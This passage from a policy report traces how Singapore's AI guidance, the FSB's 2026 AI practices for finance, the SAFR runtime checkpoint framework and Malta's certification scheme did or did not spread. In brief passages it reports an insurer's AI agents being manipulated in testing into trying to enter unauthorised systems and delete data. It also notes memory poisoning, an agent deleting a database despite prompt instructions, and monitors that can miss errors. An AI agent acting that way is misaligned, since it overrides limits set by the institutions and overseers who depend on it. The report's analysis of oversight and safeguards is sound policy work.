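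Human approval is a weak safeguard if reviewers stop paying attention, and they are more likely to approve a request without reading it when the agent has already been right 500 times. IMDA therefore recommends auditing the human oversight, and the May version suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Both measures are useful because a reviewer may never overrule an agent that performs well, but approving a twenty-page contract in four seconds shows that the reviewer did not read it.

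For monitoring, IMDA recommends that companies log what agents do, release them gradually and keep testing them in use, since nobody can anticipate every risk. The May version adds advice on managing changes, because a small change to a complex system can have large effects. It also distinguishes controls built into the system from instructions in a prompt. An agent told not to delete a database might do it anyway unless the system denies it permission.

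No one has shown that any foreign regulator has borrowed from this framework, though others have taken up the same subject. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports on a note from CNIL, the French data protection authority, and lists British, Spanish and Singaporean guidance as part of the same fast-growing body of commentary. It does not suggest that the European regulators drew on Singapore's guidance. Regardless of what Singapore did, they had a new technology to respond to and data protection law to apply to it.

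Even a close resemblance would be hard to interpret, because IMDA also borrowed from sources that an official in Paris or London could have read. Its distinction between what an agent can do and how freely the agent can decide comes from the World Economic Forum, and it cites an institute at Columbia University for the degrees of human involvement. Part of its description of an agent's components comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

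### Influence, or an easy text to sign?

Singapore's influence on the ASEAN guide is as well documented as any influence in the financial cases. Singapore published its framework first and led the drafting of the guide, which cites the framework and repeats its wording. Shared concern about AI might explain why ASEAN wanted a guide, but not why the guide has the same four parts and the same fictional loan applicant as Singapore's framework.

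However, the other governments' ministers could endorse the guide in February 2024 without hiring an official or changing a rule, then or later. Most of it is advice to companies, and the ASEAN Magazine's *The ASEAN Economic Community Digest* calls it "business-friendly" in its title. It has no deadline for members and no peer assessment like the Basel Committee's.

Both readings are probably right. The members accepted Singapore's text because they needed one and Singapore had one ready, along with people who could adapt it. The guide's light demands help explain why all ten accepted it, since ASEAN works by consensus and a single objection could have blocked a draft that placed burdens on governments.

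Singapore has influenced what the region recommends, but there is much less evidence of any effect on companies or regulators. The case studies describe what six organisations do but don't show that the guide, or Singapore's framework before it, led them to do it. *From Paper to Practice*, a study published in Singapore in 2024, proposed further measures to make the guide more useful as a safeguard. Better evidence would be, for example, a bank in Manila that began letting customers ask a person to review an AI decision because the guide recommends it.

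Singapore's advice on agents could well follow the same path and become a voluntary ASEAN guide in the next year or two, since Singapore leads the working group and has a finished text to offer it. Governments could endorse this guide as easily as the first two, but companies would still have to decide whether to pay for the checkpoints.

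## The Financial Stability Board's 2026 practices for AI

The other ASEAN members are Singapore's neighbours, and none is a major financial power. The FSB is harder to persuade because its members include the United States, China and the largest European economies. In 2026 a Singaporean official led the FSB group that drafted 12 practices for financial institutions that use AI. The practices are a good indication of what a small regulator can achieve by leading an international committee.

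### An American request and a Singaporean drafter

The FSB published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) as a consultation report on 10 June 2026, took comments until 22 July, and issued the final version on 15 October. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, led the workstream, according to an FSB press release (2026). Ho had presented MAS's own draft guidelines on AI risk in November 2025, seven months before the FSB's draft.

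Ho did not have the final say, since the workstream belongs to a standing committee chaired by Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. The United States also held the G20 presidency and had asked for the report (Basar, 2026, *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*).

Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that, in a speech on 7 July, Bowman described working with foreign regulators to emphasise innovation in banking, including AI, and argued for lighter regulation of low-risk uses. Bowman's committee would presumably have resisted a draft full of compulsory controls, whoever wrote it.

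### The 12 practices

The first four practices apply to the whole organisation. The other eight apply to individual AI systems, from the decision to use one through to its daily operation.

| | Practice | What the institution does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strategic direction and oversight | The board fits AI to the business strategy and decides how much risk to accept |
| 2 | Governance and accountability | Gives people clear responsibilities for AI |
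| 3 | Risk management | Adds AI to its existing risk framework and records where it uses AI |
| 4 | Adaptability | Updates its skills and controls as AI changes |
| 5 | Risk assessment | Judges how important and how risky each use is, before deployment and afterwards |
| 6 | Selection | Chooses AI that suits the task and the risk |
| 7 | Data governance | Keeps data accurate, complete and secure |
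| 8 | Explainability | Prefers AI it can explain, where feasible, or adds other controls |
| 9 | Performance | Tests systems and monitors them in use |
| 10 | Human oversight | Matches supervision to a system's risk and autonomy |
| 11 | Cyber security | Prepares for attacks that use or target AI |
| 12 | Third parties | Manages its dependence on outside suppliers |

The FSB calls its practices a menu. A small insurer with one low-risk chatbot can adopt just the practices relevant to it, while a large bank that uses AI in critical functions may need stronger versions.

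The final version keeps the draft's 12 subjects in the same order. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FSB added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risks after the consultation. The FSB had asked respondents whether the draft struck the right balance between AI in general and newer forms such as agents, so the material on agents may well have come from their answers rather than from MAS.

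### Monitoring an agent's performance

Practice 9 covers testing before release and monitoring afterwards. The FSB says institutions need both because a model trained on past data may do badly in new market conditions, and a supplier may change the model inside its product without properly telling customers. Some of an agent's mistakes may also appear only when it is working on live systems.

Agents are also hard to monitor because they can take hundreds of steps to finish a task and may go wrong at any of them. Even a low error rate per step can lead to frequent mistakes over a whole task. A hypothetical agent that takes 300 steps per task, with an independent 0.1 percent chance of error at each step, would make at least one mistake in about 26 percent of its tasks.

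The FSB acknowledges that detecting such mistakes in real time can be very difficult, and suggests that an institution may need a second AI system to monitor the first. SAFR uses a simpler check on the agent's final proposed action, but this can miss a mistake. If the agent misreads an invoice for S$4,500 and proposes to pay a listed supplier S$45,000, a check that looks only at the payee and a S$50,000 limit will let the payment through. The bank would need monitoring to detect that suppliers were returning money.

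### Keeping people in charge

In Practice 10, the FSB asks for human oversight that suits the system's importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. It warns against assuming that oversight works just because a person is involved. Staff may trust a system too readily, and as a bank uses more agents, it becomes impractical for people to watch every decision as it happens. IMDA had reached the same conclusion in January.

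One of the FSB's case studies suggests a way around this problem. A large international bank built an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules for detecting them. Analysts review every proposed rule before the bank uses it. The bank processes millions of payments a day, far too many for people to check, but it needs relatively few new rules. SAFR divides the work similarly, with people deciding on the rules and software applying them to each transaction.

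The bank reported that the agent had helped write or update three quarters of its rules on card fraud. Fraud losses fell by more than 20 percent in the first half of its 2026 financial year, compared with the same period a year earlier. According to the case study, the agent was only partly responsible for the fall, and there is no comparison with a similar bank that lacked one, so its contribution is uncertain. Even so, SAFR's backers have published less about their own trials.

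According to DIGIT, a large life insurer found in pre-release testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The testing revealed the weakness before the agents could do damage, but no insurer can test every possible manipulation.

### What happened to the runtime safeguards

The FSB's draft describes the dangers of agents in some detail. Agents may take unauthorised and irreversible actions, leak customer data, or interact unexpectedly with other agents. Attackers may plant false information in an agent's memory to influence its behaviour over time. The draft's practices are much more general than its description of the dangers, as a comparison with SAFR shows.

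| Element of SAFR | Nearest equivalent in the FSB's draft | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on what an agent may do | The board sets boundaries, which could include a ban on fully automated decisions in critical areas | The rules, but as policy rather than software |
| Referral of some actions to a person | Human oversight in proportion to risk, and protocols for escalation | The principle, without SAFR's four outcomes |
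| Register that identifies each agent | A process for identifying and documenting uses of AI | An inventory of uses, with no identity check when an agent acts |
| Log of every proposed action | Documentation of AI and its risks | Records about systems more than about single actions |
| Check before each action takes effect | A warning about unauthorised actions, and ongoing monitoring | Nothing in the summary of the 12 practices |

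The October additions on agents and documentation probably narrowed some of these gaps. But DIGIT's summary of the final practices still includes no checkpoint that an agent must pass before it acts.

Timing explains part of the difference. MAS and its partners published SAFR on 3 July, more than three weeks after the FSB released its draft. Ho may have known about SAFR in June, but the FSB could hardly have based a consultation on an unpublished white paper.

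The kind of document the FSB was writing probably mattered more. The FSB says that it and the other standard-setting bodies favour technology-neutral approaches, and that it doesn't want to influence which AI technology a firm adopts. It also wrote the practices for every type of financial institution, including many that have no AI agents. A specific checkpoint design would not fit easily into such a document. MAS's guidelines on AI risk fit much better because they are just as broad and cover many of the same subjects, from board oversight to the AI life cycle.

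A regulator that leads a committee's drafting can therefore get its general approach into the text more easily than it can get a specific mechanism in. This is a serious limitation for runtime safeguards, because most supervisors already agreed that somebody should oversee AI, and the mechanism is the new part.

### Whose guidance the FSB cited

The draft cites small jurisdictions often. The table counts references to national and regional authorities in the draft's first 36 footnotes, which run from the introduction to the second practice. The count leaves out speeches and international bodies.

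| Authority | Citations | Separate documents |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong Monetary Authority | 4 | 2 |
| MAS | 3 | 2 |
| FINMA, Switzerland | 1 | 1 |
| OSFI, Canada's financial regulator | 4 | 3 |
| European Central Bank | 2 | 1 |
| US agencies | 2 | 2 |
| Bank of England | 1 | 1 |
| Japan's Financial Services Agency | 1 | 1 |

Hong Kong, Singapore and Switzerland account for 8 of the 18 citations, a large share for three small jurisdictions. Canada is a G7 member but has a much smaller market than the United States or the European Union. Excluding Canada, the small jurisdictions have 8 citations and the large ones have 6.

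The FSB states that financial authorities stress strong governance, clear accountability and sound risk management for AI, and it gives six documents as examples in a footnote. Two are from Hong Kong, one each is from Singapore, Switzerland, Japan and Canada, and none is from the US, the UK or the EU.

This suggests that regulators in small financial centres had written usable guidance early, and that the FSB's drafters had read it. This doesn't show that the guidance shaped the practices. Another footnote, for example, cites MAS only on how criminals use fake images to get past identity checks. Singapore also received no more citations than Hong Kong, even though the lead was Singaporean.

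### Did Singapore shape the practices?

MAS published its draft guidelines first, but other regulators had been working on AI for years. The Japanese document that the FSB cites dates from 2021, and one of the Canadian ones dates from 2023. The FSB had also reported on AI and financial stability in 2017 and 2024.

The texts share their main subjects, but no known borrowing is as distinctive as the fictional loan applicant in ASEAN's guide. The FSB designed its first four practices to inform all the others. It notes that AI standards covering every sector do the same, and gives an American document, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, as its example.

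Ho presented one text and led the work on the other, which is very strong evidence of contact but also makes any resemblance harder to interpret. MAS issued its final guidelines on 7 October, four months after the FSB's draft and eight days before the FSB's final version. Ho could have brought ideas from Singapore to the FSB, or taken comments from FSB members back to Singapore. Both texts could also have come out of the same conversations, with neither copied from the other.

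Shared problems are a strong rival explanation. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* places the draft amid growing concern about AI and cyber security, which Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos system had heightened. Every FSB member had reason to share that concern in spring 2026.

People outside government had similar ideas. In *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation*, an individual named Devin argued that the proposed controls were necessary but did not always show why relying on a particular AI output or action was justified at the time. Devin wanted institutions to be able to prove that each important action was authorised, stayed within approved limits and passed verification before anyone relied on it, and to be able to reconstruct it afterwards. These proposals closely resemble SAFR. Devin might have read the white paper,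 which came out 19 days before the deadline, but anyone who has worked with audit trails could have had the same ideas.

MAS very probably influenced the practices, because it led the drafting group for months. But no particular practice can be traced to Singapore. The case is good evidence that a small jurisdiction can take a leading role on a committee, but much weaker evidence that its own rules then spread.

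### Why the practices are not a standard

The FSB's publications are never legally binding, but its members usually commit to implementing standards. The FSB said that it did not intend the AI practices to establish an international standard or prescribe how firms should adopt AI, so that commitment does not apply to them.

The practices are also addressed to financial institutions, so a government can support them without changing any of its rules. The FSB "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to the practices, but said that following them does not excuse a firm from complying with local law.

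The FSB also limited the scope of the practices. According to Orrick (2026), it did not develop them to deal with the risks of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, although some would help. Yet frontier models were among the FSB's main worries that summer. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned about them in August in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026).

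These limits probably made agreement easier, since there is little reason for anyone to oppose a text that binds nobody. The FSB went from a draft to a final text in four months, whereas the Basel Committee took years over each capital accord.

### Will supervisors use them anyway?

The FSB (2026) lists the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks and the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network made up largely of regulators from developing countries, among the respondents. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and securities firms, addressed its letter to Bowman and Ho, welcoming the consultation and praising the FSB's leadership (GFMA, 2026). Large banks had little reason to object to a menu of optional practices. They have an interest in keeping the practices optional, since a bank that operates in thirty countries would not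 want thirty supervisors to turn the same 12 practices into thirty different checklists.

Some lawyers expect supervisors to assess institutions against the practices. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) calls the practices "likely to influence supervisory practice" and suggests that institutions compare their governance with them, keep a central inventory of AI systems and strengthen controls on suppliers. Law firms sell this kind of advice, so they have some reason to stress the influence of a voluntary text.

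The prediction is still plausible, particularly in countries with no AI guidance of their own. An examiner there who has to judge a bank's oversight of its AI agents could write questions from scratch or take them from a document the FSB has already published. Using the FSB's document is quicker and easier to defend to the bank. It also requires no new rule, so nobody would record it as adoption.

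The weight of the questions would depend on the jurisdiction, since guidance has much more force in Hong Kong, for example, than in the United States.

The trade press also made the draft sound firmer than it was. TechInformed reported that the FSB was urging firms to put stronger controls on AI agents. A manager who read only that report might well ask for a checkpoint that the practices don't specify.

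Measuring firms one at a time would still miss some risks. The public interest group Better Markets, in its *Response to Consultation*, found the FSB's list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution", but had reservations. The FSB notes that many institutions may rely on the same few AI models and react to bad news in the same way. If AI agents at fifty banks all propose to sell the same bond on the same morning, each sale could be within that bank's limits. Neither the 12 practices nor SAFR would necessarily stop the sales, because each bank sees only its own orders.

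### From the FSB to national regulators

The FSB delivered the practices to the G20 for a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors in Bangkok on 15 October. Before the meeting, Bailey (2026) sent them another letter introducing the practices and several other reports. According to Basar, the safe adoption of AI will remain an important part of the FSB's agenda in 2027. Delivering the practices to the G20 doesn't commit its members' governments to using them.

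The FSB can also reach about 70 jurisdictions outside its membership through its regional consultative groups, where members and non-members discuss its work. Many of these jurisdictions have small supervisory teams and would find a ready-made list of practices useful. If the Basel standards are a guide, they will adopt the simpler practices first. An inventory of AI systems takes fairly little work, while continuous monitoring of agents needs specialists whom a small central bank may not have.

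Securities regulators can also draw on the AI Supervisory Toolkit that IOSCO published in May 2026, a month before the FSB's draft. GFMA cited the toolkit in its response to the draft. The FSB described its practices as broadly compatible with the work of other standard-setting bodies. That compatibility is convenient for firms but will make each body's influence harder to trace. If a securities regulator in Nairobi or Lima asks about AI governance next year, its questions could come from IOSCO, the FSB, a national regulator such as MAS, or all three.

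No clear case of national adoption had appeared by early December. The Bank of Japan's notice of 16 October, *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について*, announced the final report's publication. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *AI in financial services* (2026), published the same month, gave examples of good and poor practice, but drew them from the regulator's own supervision, contact with industry and testing programmes. Seven weeks is too short to expect much more. A revised supervisory manual that cited the practices would be better evidence, especially from a country that previously had no AI guidance.

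## What made guidance spread or stall

A small jurisdiction can't enlarge its market, but it can write a clear text, publish results and send staff to committees. The table compares the eight cases with a Maltese certification scheme that seems not to have spread abroad. Years are counted from the first document in each case.

| Case and origin | First document | Years to first foreign adoption | Years to binding law | Main channel | How anyone checked compliance | Did a large jurisdiction take it up? |
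|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital (US and Britain) | 1987 | Under 1 | About 6, as national rules | Access to foreign markets | Published ratios, and peer assessment from 2012 | Yes, from the start |
| Mortgage caps (Hong Kong) | 1991 | Unclear | Never in Hong Kong | Learning | Visits by bank examiners | None backed it |
| Cyberattack tests (Britain, then the Netherlands) | 2014 | 2 | About 11 | Central bank network | A test manager and a signed statement | Yes, the EU |
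| Sharing evidence of fraud (US, then IOSCO) | 1986 | At once, since each agreement had a foreign signatory | Never, though signatories needed suitable laws | Benefits for members | Screening before a regulator could sign | Yes, from the start |
| Money-laundering rules (FATF) | 1990 | Unclear outside the group | Varied by country | Coercion | Inspections and public lists | Yes, from the start |
| Token categories (Switzerland) | 2018 | Under 1, by an advisory group | 5, with one name of three | Borrowed text | Nobody did | The EU, in small part |
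| AI governance framework (Singapore) | 2019 | 5 | None | Leading the drafting | Nobody did | No |
| AI practices for finance (FSB, Singaporean lead) | 2026 | None known yet | None | Committee | Nobody does | The US asked for them |
| Technology certificates (Malta) | 2018 | None known | None | None | Approved auditors | No |

The burden on adopters explains much of why guidance spread or stalled. The Swiss token names reached an EU advisory group in eight months, and using them obliged nobody to do anything. Burdensome rules spread when adopters got something in return, such as access to foreign markets, one cyberattack test instead of three, or not being on the money-laundering list. Hong Kong's mortgage cap is the exception. It spread even though it kept some people from buying homes and no foreign government rewarded a country for having one.

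Being easy to adopt wasn't enough to make a text spread quickly. Singapore's first AI framework required nothing of governments and still took five years to become an ASEAN guide.

### Five conditions

The next table scores each case on five conditions that might explain why guidance spreads. Some of the scores are judgment calls.

| Case | Text ready to copy | Visible results | Firms wanted one rule | Originator had a seat | Large market behind it |
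|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Yes | No | Some did | Yes | Yes |
| Mortgage caps | One number was enough | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cyberattack tests | Yes | Very few | Probably | Yes | Yes, later |
| Sharing evidence | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Money laundering | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Token categories | Yes | No | Unclear | No | Partly |
| Singapore's AI framework | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
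| FSB practices | Yes | No | Banks wanted them optional | Yes | Partly |
| Malta's certificates | Yes | No | No | Yes, in the EU | No |

**A text ready to copy** seems necessary for guidance to spread, if a single number counts as a text. This finding is weak because most published guidance is easy to copy. Malta's statute and detailed guidelines in English were not enough for its approach to spread. Brevity may matter more, since FINMA's three names for types of token spread further in Europe than MAS's longer case studies on the same subject.

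Guidance can spread without **visible results**. Only Hong Kong had a striking record before most of its followers acted, and most of the other texts still spread. Hong Kong's is also the only case in which a small jurisdiction's costly rule spread with neither a seat nor a large market behind it, so good results may substitute for both. That conclusion rests on one case, and the 2008 crisis had made regulators unusually keen to find new tools.

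The cases conflict most over how much the spread of guidance depends on **firms that want one rule everywhere**. Banks' plans to expand abroad helped spread the capital standards, and mutual recognition made a common cyberattack test attractive. But money-laundering rules spread despite resistance from bankers in the havens, and securities firms had wanted to keep their clients' trades confidential. Firms' support helps, but enough pressure from large states can replace it.

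**A seat on a drafting committee** also helps. It got Singapore's wording into the ASEAN guide and the Dutch test into an EU framework, though Hong Kong and Switzerland spread their guidance without one. At the FSB, a seat seems to have helped general principles more than mechanisms such as SAFR's checkpoint.

**A large market** seems almost necessary to make a costly rule binding in many countries. Mortgage caps are again the exception, though each country chose its own percentage. Large jurisdictions also change what they adopt. The EU kept most of the Dutch test but only one of the three Swiss token names.

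Guidance also spread when something had alarmed regulators or given them a deadline, and this sixth condition fits the cases at least as well as the other five. The Latin American debt crisis came before the capital standards, the 2008 crisis before most mortgage caps, and a wave of token sales before the Swiss categories. Although a small regulator can't bring about such an event, it can prepare a text in advance.

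### The documents nobody remembers

These comparisons have a serious selection bias, since most of the cases are in the table because the document spread. A guideline that no foreign regulator copied leaves few records, and its publisher has no reason to advertise the fact.

Nobody has compiled a full list of financial guidance from small regulators, so the chance that an easy-to-copy text will spread abroad is unknown. Studying only the texts that spread can't reveal it. If, to use invented figures, small regulators published 100 guidelines, 90 of them easy to copy, and eight spread abroad, all eight might be easy to copy. Even then, only about 9 percent of the easy-to-copy guidelines would have spread.

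The cases are not independent either, because the United States and Britain were behind several of them and the same few committees appear repeatedly. There is also a bias in the other direction, since some adoption leaves no public record, such as when a bank quietly applies a Singaporean control in London.

Failures within the successful cases partly remedy this, because the version that spread and the one that didn't have much in common. Volcker's capital proposal failed, but another succeeded once Britain had joined the United States. IOSCO's enhanced memorandum, which requires more than the original, has far fewer signatories. Non-members of the Basel Committee adopted Basel II's simple rules far more often than its complicated ones. Each pair came from the same committee, but the burden of adopting or the pressure to adopt differed. This supports the view that burden and pressure matter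 more than a good text.

### Malta's certificates

Malta's scheme is a useful example because its failure to spread is fairly well documented. The Parliament of Malta's *Innovative Technology Services and Arrangements Act* (2018) allowed a new regulator, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), to certify technology, starting with blockchain software. Stephen McCarthy, the MDIA's first chief executive, traced the idea to the boom in initial coin offerings, when people invested in technology that did not perform as promised. WhosWho.mt's *The business of innovative technology assurance and why it matters* reports that MDIA-approved auditors would check that a system did what its operator claimed, "no more and no less".

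The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) extended its certification scheme to AI in summer 2020. According to *AI Certification* (2021), applicants had to explain how their system dealt with failures and followed Malta's ethical framework, name a responsible administrator, and disclose some of this to users. Each certificate covered one system in one use. The paper rated the scheme as highly feasible because a dedicated regulator ran it. The scheme was voluntary, and the paper predicted that governments, businesses and consumers would create demand by preferring certified systems.

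The scheme met several conditions for spreading. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues (2021) wrote that, to their knowledge, it was the first legal framework for AI assurance that a national authority had put into practice. Three of them were MDIA officials and another worked at KPMG. MaltaToday's *DELTA Summit* lists KPMG, PwC and BDO among the first approved auditors. They had offices around the world, so they could have sold the same service elsewhere. Malta also had a vote in the EU, and MDIA led Malta's negotiations on the AI Act.

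Uptake of MDIA's certification appears to have been very low. MDIA's annual reports for 2022 and 2025 don't give the number of certificates, so the nearest substitute is its revenue. MDIA's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) puts revenue from its own operations at €108,500 in 2021 and €20,000 in 2022, compared with regular government subsidies of about €2.15 million and €2.40 million. Certification fees are probably part of that revenue, in which case they came to at most €20,000 in 2022. That year MDIA spent €428,435 on information services, mainly promotion, publications and conferences.

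Income is an imperfect measure of uptake because an authority can waive its fees to attract applicants. MDIA's *Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines*, an early consultation paper, had raised the possibility of rebates for start-ups. But even allowing for generous rebates, an income of €20,000 is not evidence of a busy scheme.

People sometimes cite a more dramatic figure from MaltaToday's *Malta's cryptocurrency flop*, that 70 percent of crypto firms gave up on getting a Maltese licence. That figure concerns a different scheme, run by the country's financial regulator. Malta Business Weekly's *70% of "Blockchain Island" firms have given up* reports that the regulator had received 340 preliminary applications and had not yet issued any licences. The two schemes were connected because the regulator required a systems audit from crypto firms that wanted a licence, so a firm that gave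 up on the licence no longer needed the audit.

Malta's officials gave several reasons for the difficulties. Stephen McCarthy acknowledged in an interview with MaltaCEOs that full certification could be "a barrier to entry for start-ups", whose technology was still changing. He also thought businesses lacked awareness of innovative technology. His successor, Kenneth Brincat, told BusinessNow in December 2021 that skilled people were very hard to find in a small country.

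These explanations are plausible, but they come from the people who ran the scheme. They omit the simpler explanation that few customers had a reason to ask for the certificate. It gave a company no right to sell anything abroad, and Brincat described its value largely as peace of mind and an edge over competitors. Audits were used when someone with authority insisted on them. According to WhosWho.mt, Malta's health ministry refused to launch a contact-tracing app until an approved auditor had reviewed it.

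MDIA then made its services easier to use. It opened a sandbox in May 2021 to prepare developers for certification, and later offered online shops a cybersecurity questionnaire of about 50 questions. Its *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025 describes the 2018 approach as "now replaced" by a technology recognition framework with graded levels of assurance. Its *DLT* page instead presents the framework as a development of the old scheme. The certificate no longer has its own entry in *Recognitions*, MDIA's list of what it issues.

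McCarthy told MaltaCEOs that other countries were following Malta's example, but named none. He also said that the European Commission was proposing the same model. Malta did act before the EU, and the AI Act requires some AI systems to be assessed before sale. But that requirement is better explained by earlier EU law, which had required similar assessments of medical devices and machinery for decades. In 2021 Brincat hoped that MDIA would inspire other countries to set up similar bodies within five years, a period that ends in December 2026. Other EU members now have authorities for AI, but the AI Act requires them to.

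MDIA's sandbox has attracted more interest abroad than its certificate, although it is also small, with ten active applications in 2025. Several EU members asked for presentations on the sandbox, while nobody seems to have needed one on the certificate. These requests don't show that other countries adopted the sandbox. MDIA also presented it to the EU's AI Board and contributed to a group drafting EU rules on sandboxes. MDIA had offered both schemes and had the same seat in Brussels for each, so the sandbox probably drew more interest because the AI Act requires member states to provide AI sandboxes and officials elsewhere needed a model.

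### Where this leaves runtime safeguards in finance

SAFR has a text that other regulators can copy, but no results yet comparable to Hong Kong's low arrears after the crash. The framework was five months old in early December 2026.

Support from firms is harder to judge. Payment networks and global banks helped write SAFR, but Malta's experience suggests they may not apply it everywhere. Three international accounting firms were ready to audit technology in Malta, yet the certificate did not spread to other countries. Taking part in a scheme requires little of a large firm and gives it some influence over the rules. A better sign would be a bank installing the checkpoint in a country where no supervisor has asked for it, and keeping it after the first complaint about a delayed payment. The identity check has better prospects than the rest of SAFR, because payment networks need to recognise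 agents from many companies.

MAS's committee seats are likely to lead to more general advice, like the FSB's practices. No large market has adopted SAFR itself. Even MAS has not made it a supervisory expectation, so a foreign regulator that required it would go further than Singapore has.

On this record, SAFR's vocabulary and some form of agent identification have a good chance of spreading within finance over the next few years. A general expectation that banks limit what their agents can do is also likely, though it might well have emerged without Singapore. Several major financial centres are much less likely to require checks on each action before it takes effect, unless a large supervisor adopts the idea or an agent causes a loss big enough to frighten other supervisors. The Basel Committee could issue a standard in response to such a loss, but even a fairly quick response by its measure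 would take years.

### What a supervisor could learn from the log

A rule is more useful to foreign supervisors if they can tell whether a bank follows it. SAFR's records are meant to help with this, and the audit log would let supervisors carry out several checks. Baker McKenzie describes the records' purpose as supporting review, accountability and remediation "when outcomes diverge from intent".

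1. **Look for payments that avoided the checkpoint.** The supervisor compares the log with the bank's payment records. If an agent made 10,000 payments and the log has 9,940 entries, 60 payments need an explanation.
2. **Apply the rules again.** The supervisor runs logged proposals through the bank's written rules. If the rules would have refused a payment that the software allowed, the software is faulty or someone changed it.
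3. **Examine the human reviews.** Suppose the software refers 2,000 payments a day to two employees who each work eight hours. They have less than 30 seconds per payment, so their approvals mean very little.
4. **Try tighter limits on past payments.** The supervisor can see how many payments a lower limit would have stopped, and whether any of these later turned out to be mistakes or fraud.

None of these checks shows whether the agent gave its true reasons, or whether the rules the bank wrote for itself were sensible. Malta's certificates had the same weakness, because an auditor could confirm that a system did what its operator had promised even if the operator had promised little.

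It would therefore be easy to comply with SAFR only on paper, and hard for others to notice. In a hypothetical example, two banks each have an agent that makes 100,000 payments a month, the largest of which is S$48,000.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per payment | S$50,000 | S$5 million |
| New payees | Refused | Allowed |
| Payments blocked last month | 0 | 0 |
| Log complete and free of tampering | Yes | Yes |
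| S$400,000 payment to a thief's new account | Refused | Goes through |

Both banks have installed every component, and both can truthfully report that no agent broke a rule. Bank B's safeguard would stop almost nothing, because its limit is about 100 times its largest normal payment. A supervisor who counted blocked payments would see no difference between the two banks. Bank B isn't necessarily acting in bad faith. Its staff may have set a high limit during testing to avoid false alarms and never lowered it.

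The supervisor could find the difference by reading the limits, but testing is more reliable because a large bank may have thousands of rules that interact. The supervisor could have an agent propose 100 forbidden payments to accounts the supervisor controls, and count how many go through. If the safeguard stops all 100, and they are a fair sample, the supervisor can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than about 3 percent of such payments. A clever thief would try something the sample doesn't include, so the supervisor would need to update the tests regularly.

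The supervisor would also have to count legitimate payments that the safeguard wrongly blocks, since a bank could pass the first test by blocking every payment. SAFR lacks a result that supervisors in different countries could compare without agreeing on a common payment limit, and the two rates together would provide one. MAS could publish the totals for a group of banks without naming any of them. Poor results would be embarrassing, but good ones would give foreign regulators a reason to copy SAFR that doesn't depend on Singapore's reputation.

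## Whether runtime requirements can reach AI developers outside finance

MAS can ask a bank how it controls an AI agent, but it has no such power over the company that built the model. The few companies that build the strongest models are mostly in the United States and China, and none needs a licence from Singapore to train or test one. CNA reports that MAS's October guidelines make banks responsible for AI from outside suppliers, but the guidelines do not regulate the suppliers. Runtime requirements might still reach developers through their contracts with banks, technical standards that agents share, or tests that governments run together.

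### What banks can ask of a supplier

A bank that buys access to a model can set conditions. Venable's *Technology Vendor Contract Review for Financial Institutions* advises banks to seek audit rights and documentation, because they may be unable to answer their regulators' questions if the contract keeps them from seeing how a model works. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, also recommends approval rights and notice of incidents.

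Large banks have already got developers to change their terms. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could detect misuse spread over many sessions. Many regulated firms found it difficult to use a model on those terms. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company then designed an alternative with more than 100 customers, and consulted every American bank classed as globally systemically important. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software still scans the logs, but the customer's staff review whatever it flags. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

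The banks gained control of their data but did not get a safer agent. Anthropic says none of the new options changes how the model behaves. The monitoring is meant to detect serious misuse such as cyberattacks, so it might miss a payment to the wrong supplier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the feedback came from a self-selected group of large buyers. A medium-sized bank in Singapore would presumably have to accept the terms those buyers negotiated.

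A bigger problem is that a contract covers only the service the bank buys. The bank can require a checkpoint for the agent that pays its invoices, but it has no say over how the developer tests its next model.

British financial law reaches suppliers directly, but it has a similar limit. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* explains that since 13 July 2026 regulators have been able to make and enforce rules for Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, but only for their services to the financial sector. A parliamentary committee had recommended designating AI providers as well as cloud providers, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026), but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the first four companies designated.

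A supplier's own government can also override its contracts. On 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government revoked the order on 30 June. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. During the suspension, audit rights would have been little use to a Singaporean bank that relied on these models.

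Foreign banks have since been looking for additional suppliers, according to Risk.net's *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*. Alternatives may strengthen their negotiating position. But a bank that switches to a model it can download and run itself may have no supplier to impose conditions on.

### Standards that agents share

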